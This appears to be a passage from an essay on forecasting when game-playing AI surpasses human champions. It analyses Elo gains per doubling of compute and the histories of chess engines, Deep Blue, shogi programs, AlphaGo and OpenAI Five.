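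Newer chess engines gain less from extra computation. In games with five seconds per side, 20% more time was worth 38 Elo points to Stockfish 7 and 25 to Stockfish 15. On the chess forum TalkChess, Blass (2026, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*) writes that doubling an engine's speed used to add around 70 points but adds almost nothing for the best engines today. He suspects that draws are the reason, and that engines would gain more in a version of chess without draws.

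Today's engines gain too little strength from each doubling of computation to be a good guide for a program that is about to catch up with people. In *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, a set of more than 110,000 test games, Stockfish beats Fruit, an older engine that stands in for a top human, while examining fewer than 100,000 positions per move. Deep Blue examined about 200 million per second against Kasparov. As the number of positions keeps doubling, the gain from each doubling shrinks to nearly nothing, but this happens far above human level. For a program near professional level, the old rates of 100 to 150 points per doubling are a better guide.

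### The compute needed to close a gap

If a program gains s points from each tenfold increase in compute, closing a gap of g points takes

compute multiplier = 10^(g/s)

If a program gains r points per doubling of compute, closing a gap of g points takes 2^(g/r) times its present compute. At Jones's rate of 500 points per tenfold increase, a program 300 points below the champion needs 10^(300/500) ≈ 4 times its present compute. At 60 points per doubling, it needs 2^(300/60) = 32 times. The table gives the multipliers at the measured rates for this gap and for a gap of 450 points, which is about the distance between an ordinary professional and the champion in Go.

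| Where the rate comes from | What increases | Points per doubling | For 300 points | For 450 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechMate, chess, 1988 | thinking time | 156 | 4× | 7× |
| Hex | training | 150 | 4× | 8× |
| Zugzwang, chess, 1994 | speed | 109 | 7× | 17× |
| Stockfish, chess | thinking time | 73 | 18× | 73× |
| Craftax | training | 67 | 22× | 102× |
| Connect Four and Pentago | training | 66 | 23× | 111× |

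Small errors in the rate or the gap greatly change the estimate of required compute, because both are in the exponent. At 60 points per doubling, closing a gap of 300 points, give or take 50, takes between 18 and 57 times the compute. When the gap is this uncertain, estimating the rate to a second decimal place does little to improve the forecast.

At Hex rates, closing a 300-point gap takes either four times the training compute or five times the search. Developers can also combine the two, for example by doubling the training compute and searching a little over twice as much. How long a given increase takes depends on how quickly the developer can add hardware and improve the software.

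### How far to trust these rates

The best-measured rates come from small games. Jones's largest board was 9×9, and a network could learn to play on it almost perfectly in under three hours on one graphics processor. Connect Four is small enough for a computer to solve. Nobody has run 200 controlled training experiments on full-size Go or a modern strategy video game, so forecasters have to use a rate from another game or estimate one from a few published results.

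Some evidence comes from larger games, but it combines many different programs. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) compares the ratings of historical chess and Go programs with the computing power they used. Fogelson and colleagues note that these ratings also rise roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, even though the programs range from hand-written rules to neural networks. In chess, algorithmic progress that did not depend on computing power explains only 12% of the pattern.

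The measured gain in a program's strength from each doubling of computation can go out of date when its developers improve the software. The Stockfish project estimates that, in games with a minute per side, Stockfish 14 would need about 16 times as much thinking time to match Stockfish 17. That improvement is equivalent to four doublings of computation without any new hardware. A forecast based only on the measured gain therefore tends to overstate how much hardware developers will need if they are also improving the software.

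Most of the rates also come from games between closely related programs, and gains in such games may overstate gains against humans. Two copies of one program evaluate positions the same way, so the copy that searches deeper finds nearly everything the other finds and a little more, and it can exploit the mistakes the other makes. People make different mistakes. Heinz mentions the size of rating differences in self-play as an unresolved question, and no experiment described here directly measures how self-play gains translate to games against people. If a point gained in self-play were worth 0.7 points against the champion, closing a 300-point gap would take about 430 self-play points. At 60 points per doubling of compute, that would require about 140 times the compute instead of 32 times.

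The choice of starting positions can change the result by more than that. When Stockfish 17 played Stockfish 14 with a minute per side, it led by 164 points from openings that favour one side and by 72 points from balanced ones, where most games were drawn. A forecaster needs ratings from games that start the same way as the match against the champion.

Playing strength may also start to fall short of a fitted line before the program nears perfect play. Zheng and colleagues predicted that the last tenfold increase in compute would add 224 points in Craftax, but it added about 120 among runs whose network size came from the fitted rule. At that lower rate, closing a 300-point gap would take roughly 300 times the compute rather than 22 times. The largest program scored 54% on the Craftax benchmark, well short of the maximum. In Starpilot, the last tenfold increase added about 210 of the predicted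 241 points. During part of Craftax training, a smaller network overtook a larger one. The researchers think the programs were learning to enter a dungeon and forgetting how to fight, which freed capacity and left the larger network with no advantage. They doubt that one scaling law applies to every game.

In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained AlphaZero on checkers and on Oware, a game in which players capture seeds from small pits. In both games, ratings rose steadily with network size up to a point and then fell. Players remove pieces until few are left, so the same simple endings recur in the training games. In Oware, the larger networks became better at these endings and worse at openings, which matter more because search alone can handle an almost empty board. The largest Oware network learned the openings early in training and later lost some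 of that skill.

Neumann and Gros don't expect the same cause to operate in chess or Go, where final positions usually vary far more. In Oware, networks trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the decline was not a limit of the game. A forecaster who had seen only the falling curve would have wrongly concluded that the method had failed.

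## Slow crossings: chess and shogi

Chess programs took about eight and a half years to go from beating a grandmaster in a tournament to beating the world champion in a match. Developers had entered programs in rated human tournaments since the 1960s, so by 1988 a forecaster had two decades of dated ratings. A straight line through those ratings reaches Garry Kasparov's rating in 1997, the year Deep Blue beat him.

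### From master strength to the champion

MacHack VI, the first program with a measurable tournament rating, reached about 1440 in 1966–67, according to *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master* (Berliner, 1988). That is slightly below the rating of an average tournament player. A series of programs from Northwestern University led the field through the 1970s and reached about 1900 on a supercomputer. In 1983 Ken Thompson's Belle became the first computer to earn the title of master (IEEE Spectrum's *In 1983, This Bell Labs Computer Was the First Machine*). Berliner gives Belle's rating as 2203, but the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gives 2250.

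Hans Berliner's machine, Hitech, passed Belle in 1985 and won the Pennsylvania state championship in July 1988, which lifted its estimated rating to 2405. Over the previous year, it had won all 15 games against players rated below 2200 and scored 14.5 out of 21 against masters, but only 1 out of 8 against players among the top 50 in the United States.

Deep Thought, built by graduate students at the same university, Carnegie Mellon, did much better against strong players. In November 1988 it tied for first in a California tournament and beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who started the project, reported the results in AIList Digest (1988), an email newsletter. Deep Thought's performance rating, the rating that would best explain its results, was 2745 for the tournament and about 2660 over 25 games. Hsu put Kasparov at 2830 to 2860 on the same American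 scale, which ran 70 to 100 points above FIDE's.

By the summer of 1990 Deep Thought had scored 50% in ten tournament games against grandmasters and 86% in 14 games against international masters, the rank below grandmaster. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) gives Deep Thought's official American rating as 2552, in the bottom half of the grandmaster range. The machine was therefore near professional level but far from the champion, Kasparov, who had easily beaten it in a two-game exhibition in 1989.

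Hsu and several teammates moved to IBM and built Deep Thought 2, which by 1995 was about 200 rating points below Kasparov, and then Deep Blue. In February 1996 Deep Blue was level with Kasparov after four games but lost the last two and the match, 4–2. In May 1997 it won the rematch 3.5–2.5. According to *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), the team raised the number of chess chips from 216 to 480 between the matches and redesigned the evaluation function, which judges how good a position is, increasing its features from about 6,400 to more than 8,000. They thought the search was already good enough and spent most of the time between the matches on the evaluation.

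Deep Blue may have improved less between 1996 and 1997 than its match results suggest. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* estimates playing strength by comparing each move with the choices of a strong modern engine. It rates Deep Blue's play at 2915 in 1996 and 2850 in 1997, with error margins of about 200 points either way. These estimates show no improvement, but they are too rough to rule it out. Deep Blue scored 5.5 points out of 12 over the two matches, so it and Kasparov were probably close to equal throughout.

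After IBM retired Deep Blue, commercial programs running on smaller computers took several years to catch up. Regan's list of matches includes three drawn matches against Kasparov and Vladimir Kramnik, who were successive world champions. Deep Fritz drew 4–4 with Kramnik in 2002. In 2003, Deep Junior drew 3–3 with Kasparov, and another version of Fritz drew 2–2 with him.

Then the results became one-sided. In June 2005 Hydra, a machine with 32 processors and special chess hardware, beat Michael Adams 5.5–0.5 (ChessBase, *Adams vs Hydra*, 2005). Adams was ranked seventh in the world (Princeton CITP, *Chess Computer Crushes Elite Human Player*). In late 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, by then the undisputed champion, 4–2 (FIDE, *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz*, 2006). Fox News reported that Deep Fritz ran on a powerful personal computer, whereas Deep Blue had needed a supercomputer.

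### How long the two stages took

Chess programs took eight and a half years to go from near professional level to beating the champion, counting from Deep Thought's win over Larsen to Deep Blue's win over Kasparov. A forecaster who doubts that Deep Blue would have beaten Kasparov over a long series would put the end of this stage in 2005 or 2006, making it about 17 years long.

The time between surpassing the champion and dominating is harder to measure. Hydra scored 92%, but against the world's seventh-ranked player rather than the champion. Deep Fritz scored 67% against the champion, a lead of about 120 rating points, well short of the 380 needed for domination.

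Judging by ratings, chess programs probably began to dominate the strongest humans around 2010 or 2011, 13 or 14 years after Deep Blue's win. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) puts the engine Deep Rybka 3 at about 3200 in 2011, 349 points above Kasparov's highest rating of 2851, which corresponds to an expected score of 88%. Extrapolating from the historical pace of improvement gives nearly the same date. Programs were level with the champions in 2002–03 and, at about 50 points a year, would have needed seven or eight more years to gain 380 points. The date could be off by several years because engine ratings come mostly from games between programs.

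### The forecast from a straight line

A forecaster in the summer of 1988 could have used the five ratings in this table, all on the American scale. The last column shows the best-fitting straight line, which rises 45 points a year.

| Date | Program | Rating | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | MacHack VI | 1440 | 1462 |
| 1976 | Northwestern's Chess 4 series | 1900 | 1871 |
| 1983 | Belle | 2203 | 2189 |
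| July 1986 | Hitech | 2359 | 2348 |
| July 1988 | Hitech | 2405 | 2438 |

Every rating is within 33 points of the trend line. Extended forward, the line reaches Kasparov's rating of 2830 to 2860 during 1997. Berliner made a simpler calculation, dividing Hitech's rating lead over MacHack VI by the 22 years between them, and expected a computer champion by 1998.

The forecast came so close to the actual date partly by luck. Kasparov improved after 1988, when his FIDE rating was 2760. If the forecaster had known that he would peak at 2851, and had added 70 to 100 points to convert to the American scale, the line would have reached him in 1999. Including Deep Thought's December 1988 rating of 2660 moves the forecast earlier instead, to 1995. That rating was about 200 points above the line and came from only 25 games. The official rating of 2552 in 1990 was much closer to the line, which had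 reached about 2530 by then. All these versions, made nine years ahead, fall within about two years of the actual date.

The trend line worked because it covered two decades. Hitech's rating rose from 2233 to 2359 between October 1985 and July 1986. At that pace, 168 points a year, it would have reached Kasparov's level in 1989. Over the next two years it gained only 46 points, and at that pace it would not have reached his level until 2007.

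Berliner said Hitech's progress had slowed partly because his team lost about a year rebuilding the hardware that recognizes patterns on the board. He also said its opponents had changed. Early opponents had thrown away winning positions through careless play, but by 1988 about a third of players were using their right to refuse to play computers, and most of the others had prepared. Some had collected and studied all of Hitech's published games. A program's rating can therefore stall as opponents adapt, even while the program improves.

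### Forecasting the speed needed

The IBM team instead estimated how fast a machine would have to be to match Kasparov. In *Deep Blue System Overview*, Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995) started from a gap of about 350 rating points between Kasparov and Deep Thought in 1989. They added 200 points because Kasparov had studied the machine's games beforehand, for a total of 550. Each extra ply of search was worth about 200 points and required about six times the speed, so they needed about three more plies, or 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times the speed. Deep Thought examined about 700,000 positions a second, so the new machine would have to examine about 150 million.

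The 1996 machine examined 50 to 100 million positions a second and lost. The 1997 machine won narrowly, averaging 126 million in its longer searches during the match and reaching 200 million in quiet positions. The estimate was therefore about right, although a better evaluation function also helped the 1997 machine win.

The Deep Blue team was much less accurate about when it would have that speed. In 1990 it planned to search a billion positions a second and hoped to beat Kasparov as soon as 1992. Hsu had designed Deep Thought's main chip in about six months, but Deep Blue's took more than three years. The first chips arrived in September 1995 with faults, and the corrected version came in January 1996, a month before the first match. A forecast based on computation also needs a separate estimate of when developers will have the hardware working.

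### How much came from hardware

The 45 points a year came from both faster computers and better programs. Grace (2013) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that chess programs had gained about 50 points a year over four decades, roughly half of it from hardware. She called the evidence very noisy.

The clearest evidence of software's contribution comes from tests that run old and new programs on the same computer. Compared with Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006, a later version of Rybka was about 200 points stronger and the leading engine of 2013 was 256 points stronger. Better programs alone therefore added an average of about 37 points a year, although the rating lists Grace examined moved unevenly over this period, with one big jump in 2008 and little else.

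That jump also shows how hard it is to separate the effects of hardware and software. Around the end of 2008, the Swedish rating list moved its tests to a faster computer at about the same time as it added Deep Rybka 3. Its ratings rose sharply, and either change could have been the cause. Two other lists that had not changed their hardware also showed a large jump, so part of it came from the program. The Swedish testers found that the average program gained 120 points from the new computer.

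A later estimate attributes most of the improvement to hardware. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* covers programs from 1957 to 2019, which gained an average of 37.6 points a year while the computing power they used grew by 38% a year. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points. At 38% a year, a tenfold increase takes about seven years, so growth in computing power accounts for about 34 of the 37.6 points gained each year.

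The method probably overstates the role of hardware. Programs and computers improved over the same years, so a regression on computing power alone also attributes to hardware any software gains that kept pace with it. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 post, estimated that a modern version of Stockfish could play at Deep Blue's 1997 level on an ordinary personal computer from 1994. The post puts the gain from better programs at about a hundredfold in computing power, or ten years of hardware progress.

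Comparing Deep Blue with Deep Thought is another way to check the value of speed. Deep Blue was about 180 times as fast, or seven and a half doublings. Belle gained 100 points per doubling in games against itself, and at that rate Deep Blue's extra speed should have been worth about 750 points. The actual gain was about 400, from 350 points below Kasparov to slightly above him, and some of that came from a better evaluation function. Each doubling was therefore worth at most about 55 points against Kasparov, or 80 if his preparation was worth another 200. These rough figures suggest that gains measured in self-play shrink by a fifth or more against a well-prepared champion.

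Around 1990 the two Carnegie Mellon teams disagreed about whether speed alone would be enough. Berliner and his colleagues concluded from self-play experiments that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Hsu's team expected a thousandfold increase in speed to produce a serious challenger, rated about 3400, without other improvements. Regan judges that Deep Blue landed between the two projections. It became strong enough to beat the champion but was far below the 3400 level, and its builders worked mostly on chess knowledge in their last year.

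### Why the split matters for a forecast

Extrapolating from past ratings assumes that hardware and software will both keep improving at the same pace. In 1988, the best chess machine was about 440 points below Kasparov, and machines were gaining 45 points a year. Suppose hardware and software each contributed half of that gain. If both had kept improving at that pace, a machine would have caught up with him in about ten years. Without faster computers, software gains alone would have taken about twenty.

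A program's hardware can also improve suddenly. A company that spends ten times as much on computation gains about 242 rating points, more than five years of progress at the old rate. In the 1970s, Northwestern's chess program rose by more than 200 points when it moved to a computer ten times as fast. A forecaster should therefore ask whether the program has already run on the largest computer its developers could afford. If it has not, it could surpass the strongest professionals years earlier than past progress would imply.

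The split also affects which crossing a forecast is about. In 1997 only IBM had a machine that could beat the world chess champion. By 2006, better programs and cheaper hardware had made it possible for a program on sale to the public to do it. A forecast for a program that must run on a laptop or other limited hardware should use the second kind of crossing.

### Shogi

Programs also overtook professionals slowly in shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. They lost to leading professionals, later won games against active ones, and beat a reigning titleholder only some years after that. They reached each stage later than chess programs did, partly because shogi players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. This gives far more possible moves in a typical position, so deep search takes more computation.

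The biggest change in shogi programs was in how they judged positions, while the way they searched ahead stayed much the same. Programmers had set the value of each feature by hand. Later, they had the computer adjust the values until its choices agreed with the moves professionals had played, and then had programs learn from their own games. The team behind the chess program Deep Thought had used an early form of tuning to human games, fitting about 120 values to 900 master games. In shogi, the change produced large gains without faster hardware, so a trend line fitted only to computing power would have missed much of the improvement.

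### What made the chess line extendable

Chess programmers built on one another's work for decades. Hsu based Deep Thought's chip on Belle's move generator, and Deep Blue's chip was developed from Deep Thought's. When one team slowed down, another usually took the lead. Northwestern's program, Belle, Hitech and Deep Thought held the rating record in turn, so the best rating kept rising even though Hitech's progress stalled after 1986.

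The method also improved in small steps. Programmers knew roughly how much playing strength another ply of search added, and they could get the speed for it from the next generation of computers or chips. Changes such as searching forcing moves more deeply added to this approach without replacing it. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes the resulting progress since 1951 as fairly regular. When programs for a game have just switched to a new method, there is no such history, and the pace under the old method may be a poor guide to the pace under the new one.

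Chess programmers could also measure their progress often. Programs played each other every year at the North American championship and, from 1974, every three years at a world championship. The ratings in the table came from games against people in ordinary tournaments. A $10,000 prize for reaching grandmaster level required a performance rating above 2500 over 25 consecutive games, and Deep Thought's developers claimed it in December 1988.

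Measurements became much scarcer just before the crossing. The full 1996 version of Deep Blue played only six games under tournament conditions, all against Kasparov. To prepare, the team tested a smaller version with 24 chips in two-game matches against three grandmasters. It beat one, drew with another and lost 2–0 to the third, Joel Benjamin. Outside forecasters of the Kasparov match had only these six preparatory games and the earlier trend to go on.

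## Go: from beating a professional to beating the champion

Chess programs took eight and a half years to get from beating a grandmaster to beating the world champion, while Go programs made a similar advance in five months. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in March 2016. Go programs had been improving for decades, but at a pace that suggested a win over a player of Lee's strength would come later.

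### Programs before AlphaGo

Handicap stones let Go programmers measure progress long before a program could win an even game against a professional. In the 1990s, the winner of the Ing Cup, an annual computer tournament, was given a large head start against young humans, many of them training to become professionals. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, 2013) reports that a program first won with 17 stones in 1991 and another with 11 in 1997. By the last cup, in 2000, none had won with nine, the largest handicap in regular use.

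The methods that worked in chess worked poorly in Go, because nobody had found a fast and reliable way to judge a Go position.

Monte Carlo tree search, which appeared in 2006, gets round this by playing games out to the end, where the winner is clear. The program simulates thousands of games from the current position, choosing the later moves partly at random, and records how often each candidate move leads to a win. Before each simulation it gives every candidate a score:

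score = w + C × √(log t / n)

Here w is the move's win rate so far, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, t is the total number of simulations and C is a constant. The program tries the move with the highest score, so it spends most of its time on moves that have done well but still checks moves it has hardly tried. It chooses replies the same way, building a tree of promising continuations. When time runs out, it typically plays the move it has simulated most often.

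Programs using this method soon began to beat professionals with handicaps. The table shows some of the wins that Couëtoux and colleagues list.

| Date | Program | Professional | Stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan, 8 dan | 9 |
| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 7 |
| February 2009 | MoGo | Li-Chen Chien, 1 dan | 6 |
| November 2010 | Zen | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 5 |
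| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | 4 |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida, 9 dan | 4 |

The list leaves out losses, so a program may have lost other games at the same handicap. The two games against Aoba are the best comparison because the opponent was the same. The best programs needed seven stones against her in 2008 and five in 2010. By the end of 2013, Zen and Crazy Stone ranked as 6 dan amateurs, the top of the normal amateur scale, and Couëtoux and colleagues put them about four stones below a top professional.

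Grace also found that programs improved by about a stone a year, both in the Ing Cup results and in Zen's rank on KGS, an online Go server. At that pace, programs four stones behind the best professionals at the end of 2013 would have caught up around the end of 2017. *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, which the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote shortly before the Lee match, mentions an earlier extrapolation by Hiroshi Yamashita. In 2011 Yamashita projected that programs would overtake humans in four years, which was a year too early.

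Progress then slowed. Zen had won with a four-stone handicap in March 2012, and in March 2016, the month of AlphaGo's match with Lee, it beat the veteran professional Kobayashi Koichi with three stones. If those two games are a fair guide, the older programs had gained one stone in four years and would have needed until about 2028 to close the remaining three. Many experts expected roughly the same when they said Go was still a decade away.

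Extra computation was also producing smaller gains. In tests of MoGo, the version running 2,000 simulations per move scored 90.5% against the one running 1,000, a gain of about 390 Elo points. The version running 512,000 scored 58.5% against the one running 256,000, a gain of about 60 points. More simulations hardly helped in positions with several separate fights or where a move's consequences appeared only much later. The random moves at the end of each simulated game contained too many blunders to show who was ahead.

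### How AlphaGo combined two networks with search

Silver and Hassabis (2016) explain in *AlphaGo* that the program kept the tree search and added two neural networks. One of them, the *policy network*, proposes moves. DeepMind trained it on 30 million moves from games by strong human players until it could predict the human's move 57% of the time, against a previous record of 44%. It then played thousands of games against versions of itself, and training reinforced the moves that led to wins. Without any search, the finished network could beat leading Go programs that searched enormous trees.

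The *value network* estimates who will win from a given board position. DeepMind trained it on games that the policy networks had played against themselves. It provided the quick judgement of positions that earlier Go programs had lacked.

During a game, the policy network limits the search to a few promising moves. The value network assesses the positions that the search reaches, so the program depends less on playing random moves to the end of the game. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had, but *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* estimates that the machine that beat Lee had roughly 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing power. AlphaGo therefore spent millions of times as much computation on each position.

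On a single machine, AlphaGo won 499 of 500 games against the strongest other programs. It also beat them after giving them four free moves at the start, a four-stone handicap. If the best of these programs were about four stones weaker than a top professional, AlphaGo was already close to the top professionals. This inference assumes that a stone is worth as much in games between programs as in games against people. But AlphaGo may have been especially good at beating programs whose weaknesses all came from the same kind of search.

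### The matches and the ratings

*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) lists the approximate Elo rating and hardware for each version of AlphaGo. GPUs are graphics processors, and TPUs are chips Google designed for neural networks.

| Version | Result | Rating | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 5–0 against Fan Hui, October 2015 | 3100 | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | 4–1 against Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 3700 | 48 TPUs |
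| AlphaGo Master | 3–0 against Ke Jie, May 2017 | 4800 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero | 89–11 against Master, October 2017 | over 5000 | 4 TPUs |

The ratings fit the Lee match well. Brundage puts Lee at about 3500 on this scale, 200 points below the version of AlphaGo he played. That gap implies an expected score of about 76% for AlphaGo, which scored 80%. The later ratings are less informative about AlphaGo's strength against people, because they come mostly from games between versions of AlphaGo.

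AlphaGo beat Lee, one of the world's best players, five months after it beat Fan Hui. But Ke Jie had been the top-ranked player since late 2014, and AlphaGo did not play a match against him until 19 months after the Fan Hui games. The 4–1 win over Lee alone also doesn't prove that AlphaGo was stronger even than Lee, because a player would do at least that well in 19% of five-game matches against an equal opponent.

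Grace therefore uses the later versions and dates superhuman Go to 2017. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke. It would have been the favourite against Ke if that earlier version would have won more than 11% of its games against him, which seems very likely after a 3–0 win.

Between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, the Master version of AlphaGo won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. A player with a 95% chance of winning each game would have only about a 5% chance of winning all 60. The games were quick, which probably favoured the program, but they suggest that AlphaGo was dominating the best humans within 15 months of its first win over a professional. Chess programs probably needed 13 or 14 years after Deep Blue's win to dominate.

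### What an observer could have known in January 2016

DeepMind announced the Fan Hui result on 27 January 2016, together with the plan to play Lee in March. AlphaGo's October rating was about 3100, roughly 400 points below Lee's. A player 400 points behind should win about 9% of games and has less than a 1% chance of winning a five-game match. If AlphaGo had stopped improving in October, Lee would have been right to expect an easy win. The forecast therefore depended almost entirely on how much AlphaGo could improve in the five months between October and March, three of which had already passed.

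DeepMind's tests showed that AlphaGo played better with more hardware. Its rating was about 2200 with 48 ordinary processors and one GPU, and well over 3000 with 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs. Brundage points out that this took it from amateur to professional level with no change to the method. The tests allowed only two seconds per move. He extended the trend to the equivalent of about five minutes per move, closer to the conditions of the Lee match, and estimated a rating of about 3500, Lee's level.

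That projection requires a gain of only about 55 points per doubling of computation, since five minutes is 150 times as long as two seconds, or a little over seven doublings, and the total gain is 400 points. MoGo was still gaining about 60 points per doubling at the top of its range. But Brundage assumed that returns would not shrink as the program got stronger, and he acknowledged that they might.

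The program was also still improving. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had said that the team was working on every part of AlphaGo, and it had hired Fan Hui to help. Hassabis, unlike anyone outside the company, could compare the current version with the October one, so his confidence was some evidence, though a company promoting its own match has reasons to sound confident. Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* reports that the version that played Lee took several months to train.

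Neural networks were new to Go, nobody had found their limit, and other teams were making fast gains with them. Facebook's program darkforest reached 5 dan on KGS, two or three ranks higher than a few months earlier, and its developers listed several easy improvements still to make. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly because its developer had added neural networks. Brundage also cites Atari video games, where similar learning methods were near human level only around 2014 and 2015, but by early 2016 their median score across games was well above human level.

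There were also good reasons for caution. Fan Hui held the second-lowest of nine professional ranks and was probably several hundred rating points below the champion. Five wins are also a small sample, since a program with a 55% chance of winning each game against him would win all five about 5% of the time. Fan also won two of five informal games against AlphaGo, played with much less thinking time. AlphaGo's combined score of 8–2 is consistent with anything from being slightly weaker than Fan to being about 600 points stronger.

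The small 9×9 board offered a precedent for a long wait between beating a professional and surpassing the best players. MoGo first won an even 9×9 game against a professional in March 2008, and Fuego beat a player of the highest professional rank in August 2009. But Zen lost six straight 9×9 games to professionals in November 2012. At the end of 2013, more than five years after MoGo's win, Couëtoux and colleagues considered programs to be on a par with the top humans on that board but still found no proof that they were better.

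Those programs used the older form of tree search, which was weak in exactly the positions that the value network was meant to judge, so an observer couldn't be sure how well the network judged them. It was also unclear how much of AlphaGo's strength came from copying human games, and a program that depended on human examples might have struggled to go far beyond them. DeepMind didn't answer that question until October 2017, when it reported that AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play alone, had needed only 36 hours of training to overtake the version that beat Lee.

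In January 2016 the evidence favoured AlphaGo surpassing the best human players within a year or two. It needed another 400 rating points, the hardware tests suggested that more computation could supply most of them, and its networks were improving. It was much harder to say whether AlphaGo would be strong enough by March. The most useful figure would have been the current version's score against the October version, but DeepMind had not published it. Brundage thought AlphaGo had a very good chance.

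### Whether AlphaGo broke the trend

Eliezer Yudkowsky has used AlphaGo to argue that AI abilities can jump without warning. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes him saying that AlphaGo contained very little innovation compared with earlier AI, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". Its components had many predecessors, but these would not have formed a smooth line on a graph of Go strength. If he is right, forecasters could watch the technology develop steadily and still be surprised by a sudden gain in ability.

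Brundage replies that the jump looks much smaller after adjusting for computation. With one GPU, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. The versions that were far stronger used much more hardware, and the largest used more than any earlier Go program. He would also adjust for effort, because AlphaGo was a well-funded project with a team of 15 to 20 people, whereas Crazy Stone was a small project and most Go programs had been written by individuals, pairs and university groups.

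The adjustment is incomplete because, as Brundage acknowledges, nobody ran AlphaGo and its rivals on identical machines, so the size of the improvement at equal hardware is unknown. Hardware also can't explain AlphaGo's improvement after October 2015. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) concludes from DeepMind's early tests that progress faster than the steady gains from hardware would need better algorithms, which the later versions of AlphaGo had.

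Master was about 1,100 points stronger than the version that beat Lee and ran on 4 TPUs instead of 48. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* estimates that Go programs gain 246 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, using a twelfth of the computing power should have lowered Master's rating by about 265 points. Better networks and training therefore added roughly 1,350 points in games between programs, or somewhat less if the newer chips were faster. Part of the gain came from better training data. Andy Okun, reporting from the Ke match, wrote that DeepMind had trained the version that played Ke entirely on games that earlier versions had played against themselves.

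AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump by how many years of progress it equals at the previous rate. It calls a jump moderate at ten years and large at a hundred. Of the 38 technological trends it examined, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, though the researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain such jumps. The ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 had none. The investigation's 21 completed case studies don't include Go, so they don't settle the dispute.

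The same method gives very different forecasts for Go depending on the assumed rate of progress. If the best programs had gained one stone a year from the end of 2013, they would have been a little under two stones behind the top professionals in March 2016. AlphaGo was about level with those professionals or slightly better, so it was roughly two years ahead of that forecast. To be ten years ahead, it would have had to be about eight stones stronger than Lee, and ten years later KataGo was only two or three stones stronger than Shin Jin-seo. But at the slower rate of one stone every four years, programs would have needed twelve years to close the three-stone gap between Zen and the professionals.

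The slower rate rests on two games against different opponents, which is thin evidence for a jump of more than ten years. The faster rate has more data behind it, but some of those data are old, and progress had clearly slowed by 2015. The public record supports Yudkowsky's narrower point that the strongest known program improved abruptly, but it cannot show whether progress was also abrupt inside DeepMind. Issawiki asks how many designs the team tried and how good the second-best one was. If the team went through many designs, each slightly better than the last, progress inside the company might have been smooth, and outsiders saw a jump because DeepMind published only the result.

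Brundage's data support the claim that a forecaster who knew how much computation DeepMind would use could have come close. Forecasters working from the older programs' ratings did not know that and could not have inferred it from those ratings. But Brundage reports that at a meeting about a year earlier, game AI researchers generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress in Go. After DeepMind announced its result, the hardware tests on AlphaGo were a better guide to the March match than the stone-a-year trend, because that trend described small teams with small computers.

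## Dota 2 and Stratego: more training or a better method

AlphaGo's hardware, networks and training data all improved at the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to its win over Lee Sedol. The causes of improvement are easier to separate in the video game Dota 2 and the board wargame Stratego. OpenAI's Dota program lost to professional teams in August 2018 and beat the world champions eight months later, after much more training with the same learning method. DeepMind's Stratego program cost an estimated $3 million or more to train and still lost to most of the top players it met. In 2025 a university team used a better method to train a Stratego program for less than $8,000, and it beat the most successful player in the game's history.

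### OpenAI Five's matches

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five players, each controlling a hero with its own abilities. A team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. A game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, chooses an action for each of its heroes 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times per game.

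*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) lists the program's main matches against people in a table. The table leaves out four wins over an internal team and an audience team in June 2018, before the training run that produced the later versions began.

| Date | Opponent | Wins–losses | Length of games, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Team of commentators | 2–1 | won in 22 and 25, lost in 36 |
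| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | won in 17, lost in 49 and 39 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | Pain Gaming | 0–1 | lost in 52 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | Team of Chinese veterans | 0–1 | lost in 46 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | 49, 48 and 32 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | 24, 25, 28 and 26 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | 17, 32 and 28 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 | 38 and 21 |

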